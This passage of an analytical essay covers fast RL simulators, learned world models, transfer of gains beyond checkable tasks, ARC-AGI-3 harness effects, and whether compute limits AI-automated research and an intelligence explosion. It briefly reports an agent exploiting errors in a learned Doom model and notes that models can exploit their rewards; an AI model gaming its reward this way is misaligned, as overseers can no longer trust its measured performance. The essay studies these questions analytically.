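Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report a similar experience with an online strategy game in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, then came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. They too trained only on the most informative moves, which halved the computation in each round. Their simulator runs at over 40 million frames a second on one GPU, or 24 trillion a week. The agent's network could hardly have chosen moves nearly that fast, so the network's computation probably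 took up almost all of the seven days.

### Searching for a learning rule

Searching for a learning algorithm means training agents from scratch thousands of times, so the search is feasible only if each training run is fast. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) used Brax, a physics simulator that runs on GPUs and similar chips, to look for an improvement on PPO.

Lu and colleagues searched over one part of the algorithm, the penalty that limits how much the agent's behaviour can change at once. PPO's penalty, for example, removes the incentive to change an action's probability any further once it has moved by a set proportion. They replaced the penalty's formula with a small neural network that receives the ratio r between an action's new and old probabilities, and the advantage A, which measures how much better the action did than expected. They built the network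 so that the penalty is never negative, and is zero and flat where the probability hasn't changed. Theory guarantees that any rule with such a penalty improves the agent, at least under idealised conditions.

The search used evolution strategies. It made small random changes to the penalty network, trained a new agent with each altered version, and moved the network towards the changes that produced better agents. This is simpler than DiscoRL's method, which works back through each agent's learning to find out how to improve its rule. Evolution strategies need only the agents' final scores, but they require many training runs.

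There were 672 generations of 32 agents, or 21,504 training runs of 30 million steps each. On four GPUs this took two days, so each run used about 32 seconds of one GPU. All the runs together came to 645 billion steps. At the 25,000 steps a second that Stooke and Abbeel reached with A2C on their eight-GPU server, that many steps would take about 300 days. (Atari games and simulated robots differ too much for an exact comparison.)

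The search used a single task, in which a four-legged "ant" learns to run, yet the resulting rule beat PPO on most of the other Brax tasks. It also had to use settings that people had chosen for PPO. Lu and colleagues then studied the network's behaviour and wrote a formula that imitates it:

- when A ≥ 0, penalty = max(0, (r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A / 2))
- when A < 0, penalty = max(0, A log r − 0.6 tanh(A log r / 0.6))

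For actions that went well, the incentive fades gradually instead of stopping at a fixed limit. For actions that went badly, the rule raises their probability again if it has fallen too far, so the agent still tries them occasionally. This formula, Discovered Policy Optimisation, did as well as the network. Anyone who uses PPO can add it in a few lines of code, without running a search.

In a second search, Lu and colleagues tried to learn the penalty from scratch instead of starting near PPO's formula. They used 350 of Google's TPUs for two days, or 16,800 chip-hours, compared with 192 GPU-hours for the first search. The second search rediscovered some features of PPO, but its rule did clearly worse than the one from the first search. The searches also differed in other ways, such as the size of the penalty network and the number of tasks, and both were still improving when they stopped.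 Even so, starting from a good human design helped more here than nearly 90 times as many chip-hours.

The rule may also depend on details of the program it was tuned on. Lu and colleagues point out that Brax's version of PPO contains many choices meant to shorten training time rather than reduce the amount of experience needed, and that a rule could overfit to them.

### Who gains from cheap experiments

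When a training run takes 20 minutes, one GPU can complete 72 a day and 1,000 GPUs can complete 72,000. When a run took 120 hours, one GPU needed five days to complete it and 1,000 GPUs could complete 200 a day. In both cases, a laboratory with 1,000 GPUs can run a thousand times as many experiments as one with a single GPU, so by this measure a faster simulator does not change its advantage.

But experiments have diminishing returns. When Ferreira and colleagues compared ways of tuning a small language model's training script, no method improved much after about 300 trials. If that held for robots, one GPU would now reach that point in about four days, instead of the four years it would have taken at 120 hours a run. The large laboratory would get there in minutes instead of days, so the speedup would change what it can find out less than it would for someone with one GPU.

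The programs people now use for this research are designed for many quick runs. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* processes 4 million steps a second, and its developers used to run about 200 experiments on each new game to find good settings. After they changed the optimizer, settings from Breakout worked on nearly all their other games, so the better method made much of that search unnecessary. PureJaxRL is an open-source program that keeps all of training on the GPU. Its developers advertise a speed-up of more than 1,000 times over standard software when many agents train side by side, though a single agent gains less. They recommend it for tuning settings and discovering new algorithms.

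There is direct evidence that small groups have gained. University teams built the best Stratego and Generals.io agents with 4 to 16 GPUs, and a Canadian government laboratory trained its walking robot on a gaming graphics card. Large companies paid for many of the tools: Nvidia made Isaac Gym, Google made Brax, and Seo's team works at Amazon. But the companies released these tools, so here too the benefits spread by copying.

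There is less evidence that large holders of compute can turn fast simulation into a lead. The search on 350 TPUs did not find a better learning rule. More hardware did help Ataraxos, which was considerably weaker when Sokota and colleagues trained it without spreading the work over several GPUs, but many universities could obtain 16 GPUs. A large laboratory's advantage is clearest when the network is big, as in the case where simulation took under 4% of the time. A faster simulator can't shorten that training much, and whoever has more GPUs can still train a larger network or train for longer.

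## Does progress stay in tasks that can be simulated?

The game-playing agents and walking robots in the last few sections all trained in programs that could run and score an attempt without a person. Search and reinforcement learning improve fastest in tasks where attempts are this easy to run and score, so researchers focus on them and progress is concentrated there. This could limit any growing lead for an organisation with more processors, since it can use them to play more games of Go but not to get more attempts at running a hospital.

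One claim is that gains come first in tasks that a computer can run and score, and then spread to other tasks. A stronger claim is that gains stay in those tasks, because training on them does little for anything else. Records in Go and Atari are consistent with both claims, so distinguishing them requires evidence of what agents can do outside the tasks they trained on.

### People's work inside the simulator

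Irpan's criticism of OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand, that people had to find out which conditions to vary, supports the strong version. The training program did decide how far to vary each property, such as the cube's size or surface friction, by widening the range of values whenever the hand succeeded often enough at the edge. But people supplied the list of properties, and they kept improving the simulator during the months of training. Irpan saw no general lesson about robot learning in the result. The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts on easier scrambles and 20% on the hardest.

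But much of such a list is easy to copy. Designers of later walking robots also included friction, sensor noise and random pushes in training, and they could start from what earlier teams had found useful.

A more general robot would learn many tasks at once. Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, trained single networks on up to 50 tasks for a simulated arm, such as pushing objects or opening a tap, and on 20 kinds of obstacle course for a four-legged robot. With ten arm tasks, PPO got through 200 million steps in about 22 minutes on one GPU. SAC, the algorithm that most earlier work on multi-task robots had used, took about 12 hours, because it updates its network much more often for each step. When the researchers cut SAC's updates to match PPO's, it almost never succeeded. (This applies to SAC in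 its usual form. Seo and colleagues' FastSAC, which they adapted to thousands of parallel robots, learned faster than PPO.)

Covering more tasks was harder than going faster. After a billion training steps, a plain network succeeded in about 87% of attempts on ten tasks but only 63% on all 50. With 50 tasks, each got a fifth as much practice, which probably explains part of the drop. A network with shared modules and a separate output for each task reached 79%. On obstacle courses of mixed difficulty, the plain network got 55% of the way on average, or 68% when it had to master easier courses first.

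The networks were tested only on the kinds of task they had trained on, so these results show how wide a range of tasks they could learn, not whether they could handle new kinds. Joshi and colleagues also tuned the reward for each of the 50 arm tasks to make sure the robot could learn it. Simulation made the attempts quick, but the human work still grew with the number of tasks.

### From checkable answers to other work

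Language models are a better test of transfer because developers train them by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check each answer, and people use them for all kinds of work.

In 2025, Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most had improved at mathematics, but few had improved much at other tasks. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. The model often got worse at unrelated tasks when it imitated worked solutions, but it improved on other tasks too when it learned from its own attempts by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much less than imitation did, probably because it strengthens answers that a model already gives some of the time.

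Cheng, Hao and colleagues, also in 2025, collected 92,000 checkable problems from six fields. Reinforcement learning on other fields made models better at mathematics, code and science, which are all common in pretraining text. Models improved at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and reading tables mainly when the training included those tasks. Transfer therefore seems to depend on how well pretraining prepared the model.

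The same year, Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with random rewards, and its score on a set of mathematics problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Models outside the Qwen family gained little from random rewards. Both transfer studies trained Qwen models, so some of the improvement they found may come from existing behaviors that almost any further training would bring out.

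Developers can also find ways to score other work, rather than wait for progress to transfer to it. Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on medical questions, each with a list of criteria for a good answer, and had a second model check the answers against the list. This worked better than training on a single overall rating. But such a list can leave out something important, and Irpan notes that a person has to check that the model isn't exploiting its reward.

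Language models have continued to improve at professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on multi-step assignments, at less than a third of the cost, and 6.2 points higher on consulting, finance and design projects. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't show how much of the improvement came from transfer and how much from direct training on office work, which OpenAI did some of. Either way, the model improved at work that nobody can fully simulate, which counts against the strong version of the claim.

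### Games that agents had not seen

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of unfamiliar puzzle games for testing agents. The games require no language or outside knowledge, but an agent gets no instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. People were able to solve every game. The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it needs, so trying everything doesn't earn a high score.

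These are some of the best results of 2026 on games that ARC Prize has not published:

| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% (after rescoring in April) |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

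The harness is the software that connects the model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The choice of harness greatly affects the score. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best score on the Standard harness with maximum effort.

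The 99.9% therefore can't be compared with the earlier scores in the table. The news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the change of harness. Sol would also have scored higher with more memory, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of keeping its reasoning and condensing its history. The change from 0.50% to 99.9% combines a better model with better memory, while the change from 0.50% to 62.7% holds the harness fixed.

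Even the Standard harness may not have tested all models under the same conditions. The Decoder, another news site, describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize accessed OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude. The dispute makes the July gap between Sol and Opus 5 uncertain, but a difference in interface could hardly explain a rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

Other developers soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, all in November. The list doesn't specify the harness and shows GPT-6's Provider Adapter score, so these results shouldn't be compared with the 62.7%.

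### Could practice on similar games explain the rise?

Games like these are easy to simulate and score, so a developer could write thousands of them and train a model on them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* also mentions over a million plays of the games. The leading developers have not published enough about their training data for outsiders to tell how much their models were trained on such games.

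Prior knowledge of the exact games in a test can raise a model's score a lot. Agno, a company that makes software for building agents, had GPT-5.6 write notes on the public games and gave the notes to Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, whose score rose from 37 to 96. Scores on the public games are therefore weak evidence of general skill. The scores in the table come from unpublished games, and practice on similar games should help less than practice on the same ones.

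Access to the public games isn't enough for a model to do well, since every developer has it and many recent models still do badly. On the same ARC Prize list, the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles without interaction, but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% and 2.6%. For these models, skill at one kind of puzzle carried over poorly to another, as the strong version predicts. However, a harness that kept more of their reasoning might have narrowed the gap.

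If Astra's rise came from a broad improvement, its scores on other tests should have risen too. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. Astra improved at long projects that require knowledge, but got worse at long-context reasoning and on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. Artificial Analysis then revised the index with harder tasks, and Astra tied for first with Claude Fable 5.1 on the 7 September version. The general gain was probably real but much smaller than the gain on games.

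Astra's play suggests what it may have learned. It wrote down each game's objects and rules in a compact notation and planned its moves from these notes. On the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. When ARC Prize also let it write code, it built small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against the game.

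Remembered solutions wouldn't work in an unseen game, but a practised method of finding and writing down the rules would. Astra may have learned that method by training on similar games. If so, the practice transferred to new games, though not necessarily to other work. Weaker models can also benefit from this method when people build it into the harness. Tycho, a system on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, can write a program that imitates the game, test it against what has happened so far and use it to plan. It solved all the public games for $2,986. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first open-source prize to a small language model that writes and runs Python as it plays.

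ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence against the idea that agents can only master games they have trained on. It is weaker evidence against the strong version of the claim, because the games run in a simulator with automatic scoring. They are also deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Simulators learned from video

Tycho and Astra wrote simulators for games with a few exact rules. The rules of a kitchen or a street are harder to write down, but a neural network can learn to imitate either from video. The network predicts the next frame from the recent frames and an action. An agent uses the predicted frame to choose another action, and the network predicts again, so the agent can practise without the real environment.

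Most video doesn't come with a record of the actions that produced it. Google DeepMind's first Genie model, from 2024, learned from videos of platform games by inferring the actions. One part compared successive frames and summarised the change as one of eight codes. Another part predicted the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. For the prediction to work, the codes had to stand for the changes that mattered most, such as the character jumping or moving right.

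Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a world from a written description at 24 frames a second and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. Google DeepMind had its agent SIMA pursue goals in these worlds. A later version, SIMA 2, improved by practising in them, and the company's Gemini models set the tasks and judged the attempts. In February 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced a simulator based on Genie 3 that generates camera and laser-sensor data for rare events on the road.

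Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented in September 2025, gives the clearest measurement of what an agent can learn this way. They trained a model on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, and their agent learned from the recordings and from practice inside the model, never in the game. When tested in the game, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long attempts and found a diamond in 0.7%. Reaching a diamond takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had done it without practising in the game. The model also learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions from only 100 hours of video with recorded actions, which is encouraging for tasks where video is plentiful but records of actions are scarce.

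An agent trained in a learned model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned imitation of the game Doom. The agent found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, and survived for an average of 2,086 time steps. In the real game it averaged 193, slightly less than an agent that moved at random. Making the imitation less predictable removed the trick. The agent's average fell to 918 in the imitation but rose to 1,092 in the real game.

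Small errors also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes a serious mistake in one frame out of 1,000. At 24 frames a second, it has a 24% chance of getting through a minute without one. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of less than ten seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. An agent trained in this model could learn to wait for a better item to appear, which would be useless in the real game.

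Learned simulators are slow too. Dreamer 4's model generates about 21 frames a second on an H100 when a person plays inside it, while Straka and colleagues' Generals.io simulator produces over 40 million a second on one GPU. The games are very different, and running many copies at once would narrow the gap, but each attempt in a learned simulator still takes far more compute. Training also requires a way to score each attempt. Dreamer 4 learned to recognise success from labelled events in the recordings, and SIMA 2 used Gemini to score attempts.

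### Which version holds up

The weak version fits the evidence better. Gains appeared first in tasks that were easy to run and score, but some carried over to other work, and agents learned to master games they had never seen. Developers have begun to build substitutes for simulators and scores in tasks that lack them. The strong version still describes many robots fairly well, because people have to choose the rewards and test the results on real machines. It also describes models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which can do well on one kind of puzzle and fail on another.

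How soon progress reaches a task probably depends on how much it costs to build a good enough simulator or scoring method. A learned simulator replaces some of the programming with compute and video, which suits a company with plenty of both. Google DeepMind has not released the weights of Genie 3, its learned simulator, so other groups can't use it for large-scale training on their own machines, though they can use Isaac Gym or Brax that way.

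## Automated research when compute is fixed

Computers can run and score part of AI research, since a program can measure how fast a model trains and how well it performs. Large developers now use their language models to help build the next ones. The models supply research labour, and a developer can get more of it within days by running more copies. Chips and data centres take months or years to add, so a developer's compute is roughly fixed in the short run. If extra labour alone speeds up progress, a leading developer could pull further and further ahead. But if research also needs more experiments than the chips can run, extra labour will soon achieve little.

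### Labour, compute and a ceiling

Economists often use this formula for the output F that comes from two inputs:

F = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour by people or AI agents, and a is the weight on compute. The number r sets how readily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r), and it stays the same however much of each input there is. Above 1, labour can largely make up for missing compute. Below 1, each input needs the other. (At r = 0, where the elasticity is 1, the formula turns into K^a × L^(1−a).)

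Suppose a = 0.5 and a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, which gives an output of 1. The table shows how output changes when only labour grows.

| Labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L), which is the speed-up rule for simulators again. If experiments take half of a project's time, even unlimited labour can only double its speed. Every elasticity below 1 produces a similar ceiling. Because r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and output approaches a^(1/r) × K.

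The ceiling on output is proportional to K, so a low elasticity would slow everyone down but protect the lead of whoever has the most compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, the output of a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could never exceed 0.2, however good its agents were. At a higher elasticity, labour could make up for much of the missing compute. But agents also run on chips, so a rival short of chips would also be short of automated labour.

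### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at real laboratories. (This is Cheryl Wu, not the author of KataGo.) They put the formula into a model of how algorithms improve:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects the difficulty of making more, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Once AI can fully replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows with A. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions under which growth in A then becomes explosive, meaning that it speeds up without limit:

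| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − a)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

With the invented values φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and a = 0.5, the left-hand sides are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, so only an elasticity above 1 leads to an explosion. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires φ above 1, but then human researchers could have caused one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

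The estimate of the elasticity comes from how companies respond to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy a lot more compute per employee. With an elasticity of 2, a 10% rise in relative wages goes with 21% more compute per employee. The data consist of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, from various years between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour seemed to replace compute easily.

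Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. They divided each company's research compute by the compute of its training runs, because researchers may learn mainly from runs close in size to the largest models. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, more labour would add nothing without more experiments.

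The answers conflict because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of compute halves but the largest models need ten times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much as before. Over these years, companies shifted their spending from wages to compute. If they wanted compute itself, they bought more of something that had become cheap, as companies do when it can replace labor. If they wanted frontier-sized experiments, they spent more on something that had become expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

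Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments stayed constant, and they warn that the assumption could badly distort the −0.10 estimate.

The elasticity estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It dropped to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on how much additional labour can speed up research. With a = 0.5, that ceiling would be over 300 times the starting pace. A hundredfold increase in labour would speed up research about 7 times, not far below the 10 times in the table for an elasticity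 of exactly 1.

### How high the ceiling might be

Before these estimates, people who expected a compute bottleneck mostly relied on figures from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and equipment in American manufacturing. Tom Davidson replied to them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research organisation. He first worked out what such figures imply about the fastest possible progress with today's compute, assuming a = 0.5:

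| r | Elasticity | Fastest progress, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he thinks r is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He reached this view by thinking about what a laboratory could do with abundant labour and discussing it with AI researchers. The laboratory could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the hopeless ones early and optimise every part of the code. Some of these options have no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

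But the maximum depends on a as well as r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If this means the weight on compute is about two-thirds, the maximum at r = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6, below what Davidson considers plausible. He could respond that r must then be even closer to zero, but he would be inferring r from his intuition about the maximum, and he accepts that a sceptic could argue for a lower maximum.

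He also gives reasons to distrust the manufacturing figures. In factory studies, the ratio of labour to equipment typically varies about twofold, but automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This weakens the case for a low ceiling without, on its own, supporting a high one.

Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1. The economist Charles Jones suggested that, given time, people invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. Davidson expects automated researchers to reorganise their work in days or weeks, where people would need years. They could certainly plan a reorganisation that fast, but testing it may still take a training run that lasts for weeks, which faster thinking doesn't shorten.

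Davidson also objects that the usual estimates account for adding researchers but not for making them better. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. But the formula treats a better researcher as more labour, and no amount of labour can get past the ceiling. Better researchers raise the ceiling only when they get more information from the same chips, as Li and Talwalkar did by ending the training of weak network designs early.

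Davidson considers the objection that only near-frontier experiments matter and that their number is fixed. He answers that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. That is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck. But developers also hired many more researchers and used far more compute over the same period, which may have compensated for the decline in large experiments. With compute fixed, only the growth in labour would continue.

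Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defines an explosion as algorithmic progress equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, in under a year and without more hardware.

### When better algorithms stretch the compute

The ceiling assumes that a chip is always worth the same to a researcher. But if a new algorithm trains a given model with half the compute, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Better algorithms then multiply both inputs, the experiments and the AI researchers. Doubling both inputs doubles F, so F(AK, AL) equals A × F(K, L), and the equation for progress becomes

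dA/dt = θ × A^(φ+λ) × F(K, L)^λ.

With K and L fixed, growth accelerates whenever φ + λ > 1, regardless of the elasticity. There is still a ceiling at any given moment, but it rises as the algorithms improve.

Algorithms may not help experiments and AI researchers equally. Suppose that an improvement in A multiplies the usefulness of compute by A^b and that of researchers by A^d. At an elasticity of 1, growth accelerates if

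φ + λ(ab + (1 − a)d) > 1.

If λ = 0.8, a = 0.5 and b = 1, which are again invented values, d has to be above 0.25 when φ is 0.5, but above 2.75 when φ is −0.5. So the answer depends heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The other crucial number, d, measures how much each advance in algorithms improves the AI researchers, and it has no counterpart in those industries.

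None of this helps if experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. A run that uses a tenth of a laboratory's compute still uses a tenth of it after the algorithms improve, so the laboratory can't run more of them. It has to either learn from small experiments or free chips for experiments by keeping its largest models equally capable for a while and training them with less and less compute.

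### How laboratories divide their compute

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly developed models.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Whitfill and Wu's ratio, which gives research a third as much compute as training, while You's gives it nine times as much. Part of the difference probably comes from labels, since "training" can include experimental runs. Using the wrong ratio would not change Whitfill and Wu's elasticity estimates if the true ratio stayed constant over the years, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed.

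Developers evidently think experiments are worth most of their research compute. That doesn't show how large the experiments are, or whether better researchers could manage with fewer. Running AI agents now also uses chips that could run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI did not publish the figure. Cunningham and colleagues found no such data from any laboratory, and they would need it to estimate how much of a laboratory's research effort comes from AI.

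Small experiments are more likely to be enough if algorithmic gains hold at every size. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training a language model) by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Over five years, these rates compound to a factor of 98 for the largest models and 7.6 for small ones.

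If so, some past progress in algorithms came about only because training runs were growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is a model's capability and T is its training compute. If T stays fixed, raising A helps only until A reaches T, and after that better algorithms do nothing. The real dependence on scale is surely weaker, but forecasts that treat all past progress as independent of scale will overestimate what a laboratory could do with fixed compute.

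Small groups also gain less from copying a method whose benefits depend on scale. In the earlier cases, anyone who copied a published design got the same percentage saving as its inventor. A method that mainly helps in very large runs would be much less useful to a university than to another large laboratory, even if its inventor published everything.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Most of what outsiders know about AI's part in this research comes from the laboratories, which decide what to measure and what to publish. Anthropic, for example, tests how much its Claude models can speed up a program that trains a small language model. It reports that they made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites CORE-Bench, a public test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has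 to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level at which Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, and over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work had reached AL5. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still cited the August figure in mid-October.

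Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. It has acknowledged that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index measures who does the work, not how fast research goes. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If many of them ran checks or experiments that people would otherwise have skipped, Claude's share of the work would rise without saving anyone much time.

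OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. A chart from the company's report, reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Researchers clearly find the agents useful, but spending is an input to research and doesn't measure its output.

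That same month, Anthropic reported in a system card (a safety and capability report on a new model) that AI had not led to a sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

### From 52 times to less than twice

The reported gains are smaller for measures that are closer to overall progress. The lines-of-code data and both surveys in this table come from sources that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

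| What was measured | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Speed of one training program after Claude's changes | 52 times |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times |
| Productivity with Claude, as Anthropic staff judge it | About 4 times |
| Productivity with AI, as technical workers in a METR survey judge it | 1.4–2 times |
| Anthropic's overall rate of progress | No sustained doubling |

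The 52-fold speedup measures how fast a program runs, not how fast anyone does research. It also depends on how much room for improvement the original program had. METR, which tests what AI agents can do, looked at a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each further 1% taking roughly 16 hours of human work. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, and they added only small improvements. AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini's well-tuned training was similarly small.

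*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps people pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches fills baskets quickly at first, but people still have to pick the rest. Once the low apples are gone, more robots of the same kind add little, and progress depends on how fast the robots improve, because better robots can reach higher.

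The simulator rule applies here too. If AI made half of a laboratory's work 52 times faster and didn't speed up the rest, the work overall would go 1/(0.5 + 0.5/52) = 1.96 times as fast. If AI instantly completed the 26% of work that Claude leads, the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. Human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

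Even if staff were four times as productive, overall progress might not double, because they would have the same compute for experiments. In the first table of this section, four times the labour raises output by a factor of 1.6, 2 or 2.25, depending on the elasticity. These factors are so close together that we can't use Anthropic's finding to determine whether output has a low ceiling. The difference would become obvious only with ten or a hundred times the labour.

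Staff may well be overestimating how much AI tools speed them up. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating with no more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and follow the feedback around one loop:

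1. A more capable model increases research effort by some percentage for each point on the index. This is the unknown.
2. More research effort improves algorithms. Both have roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually gives about 1% more efficient algorithms.
3. More efficient algorithms improve the next model. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so doubling it adds about 4.5.

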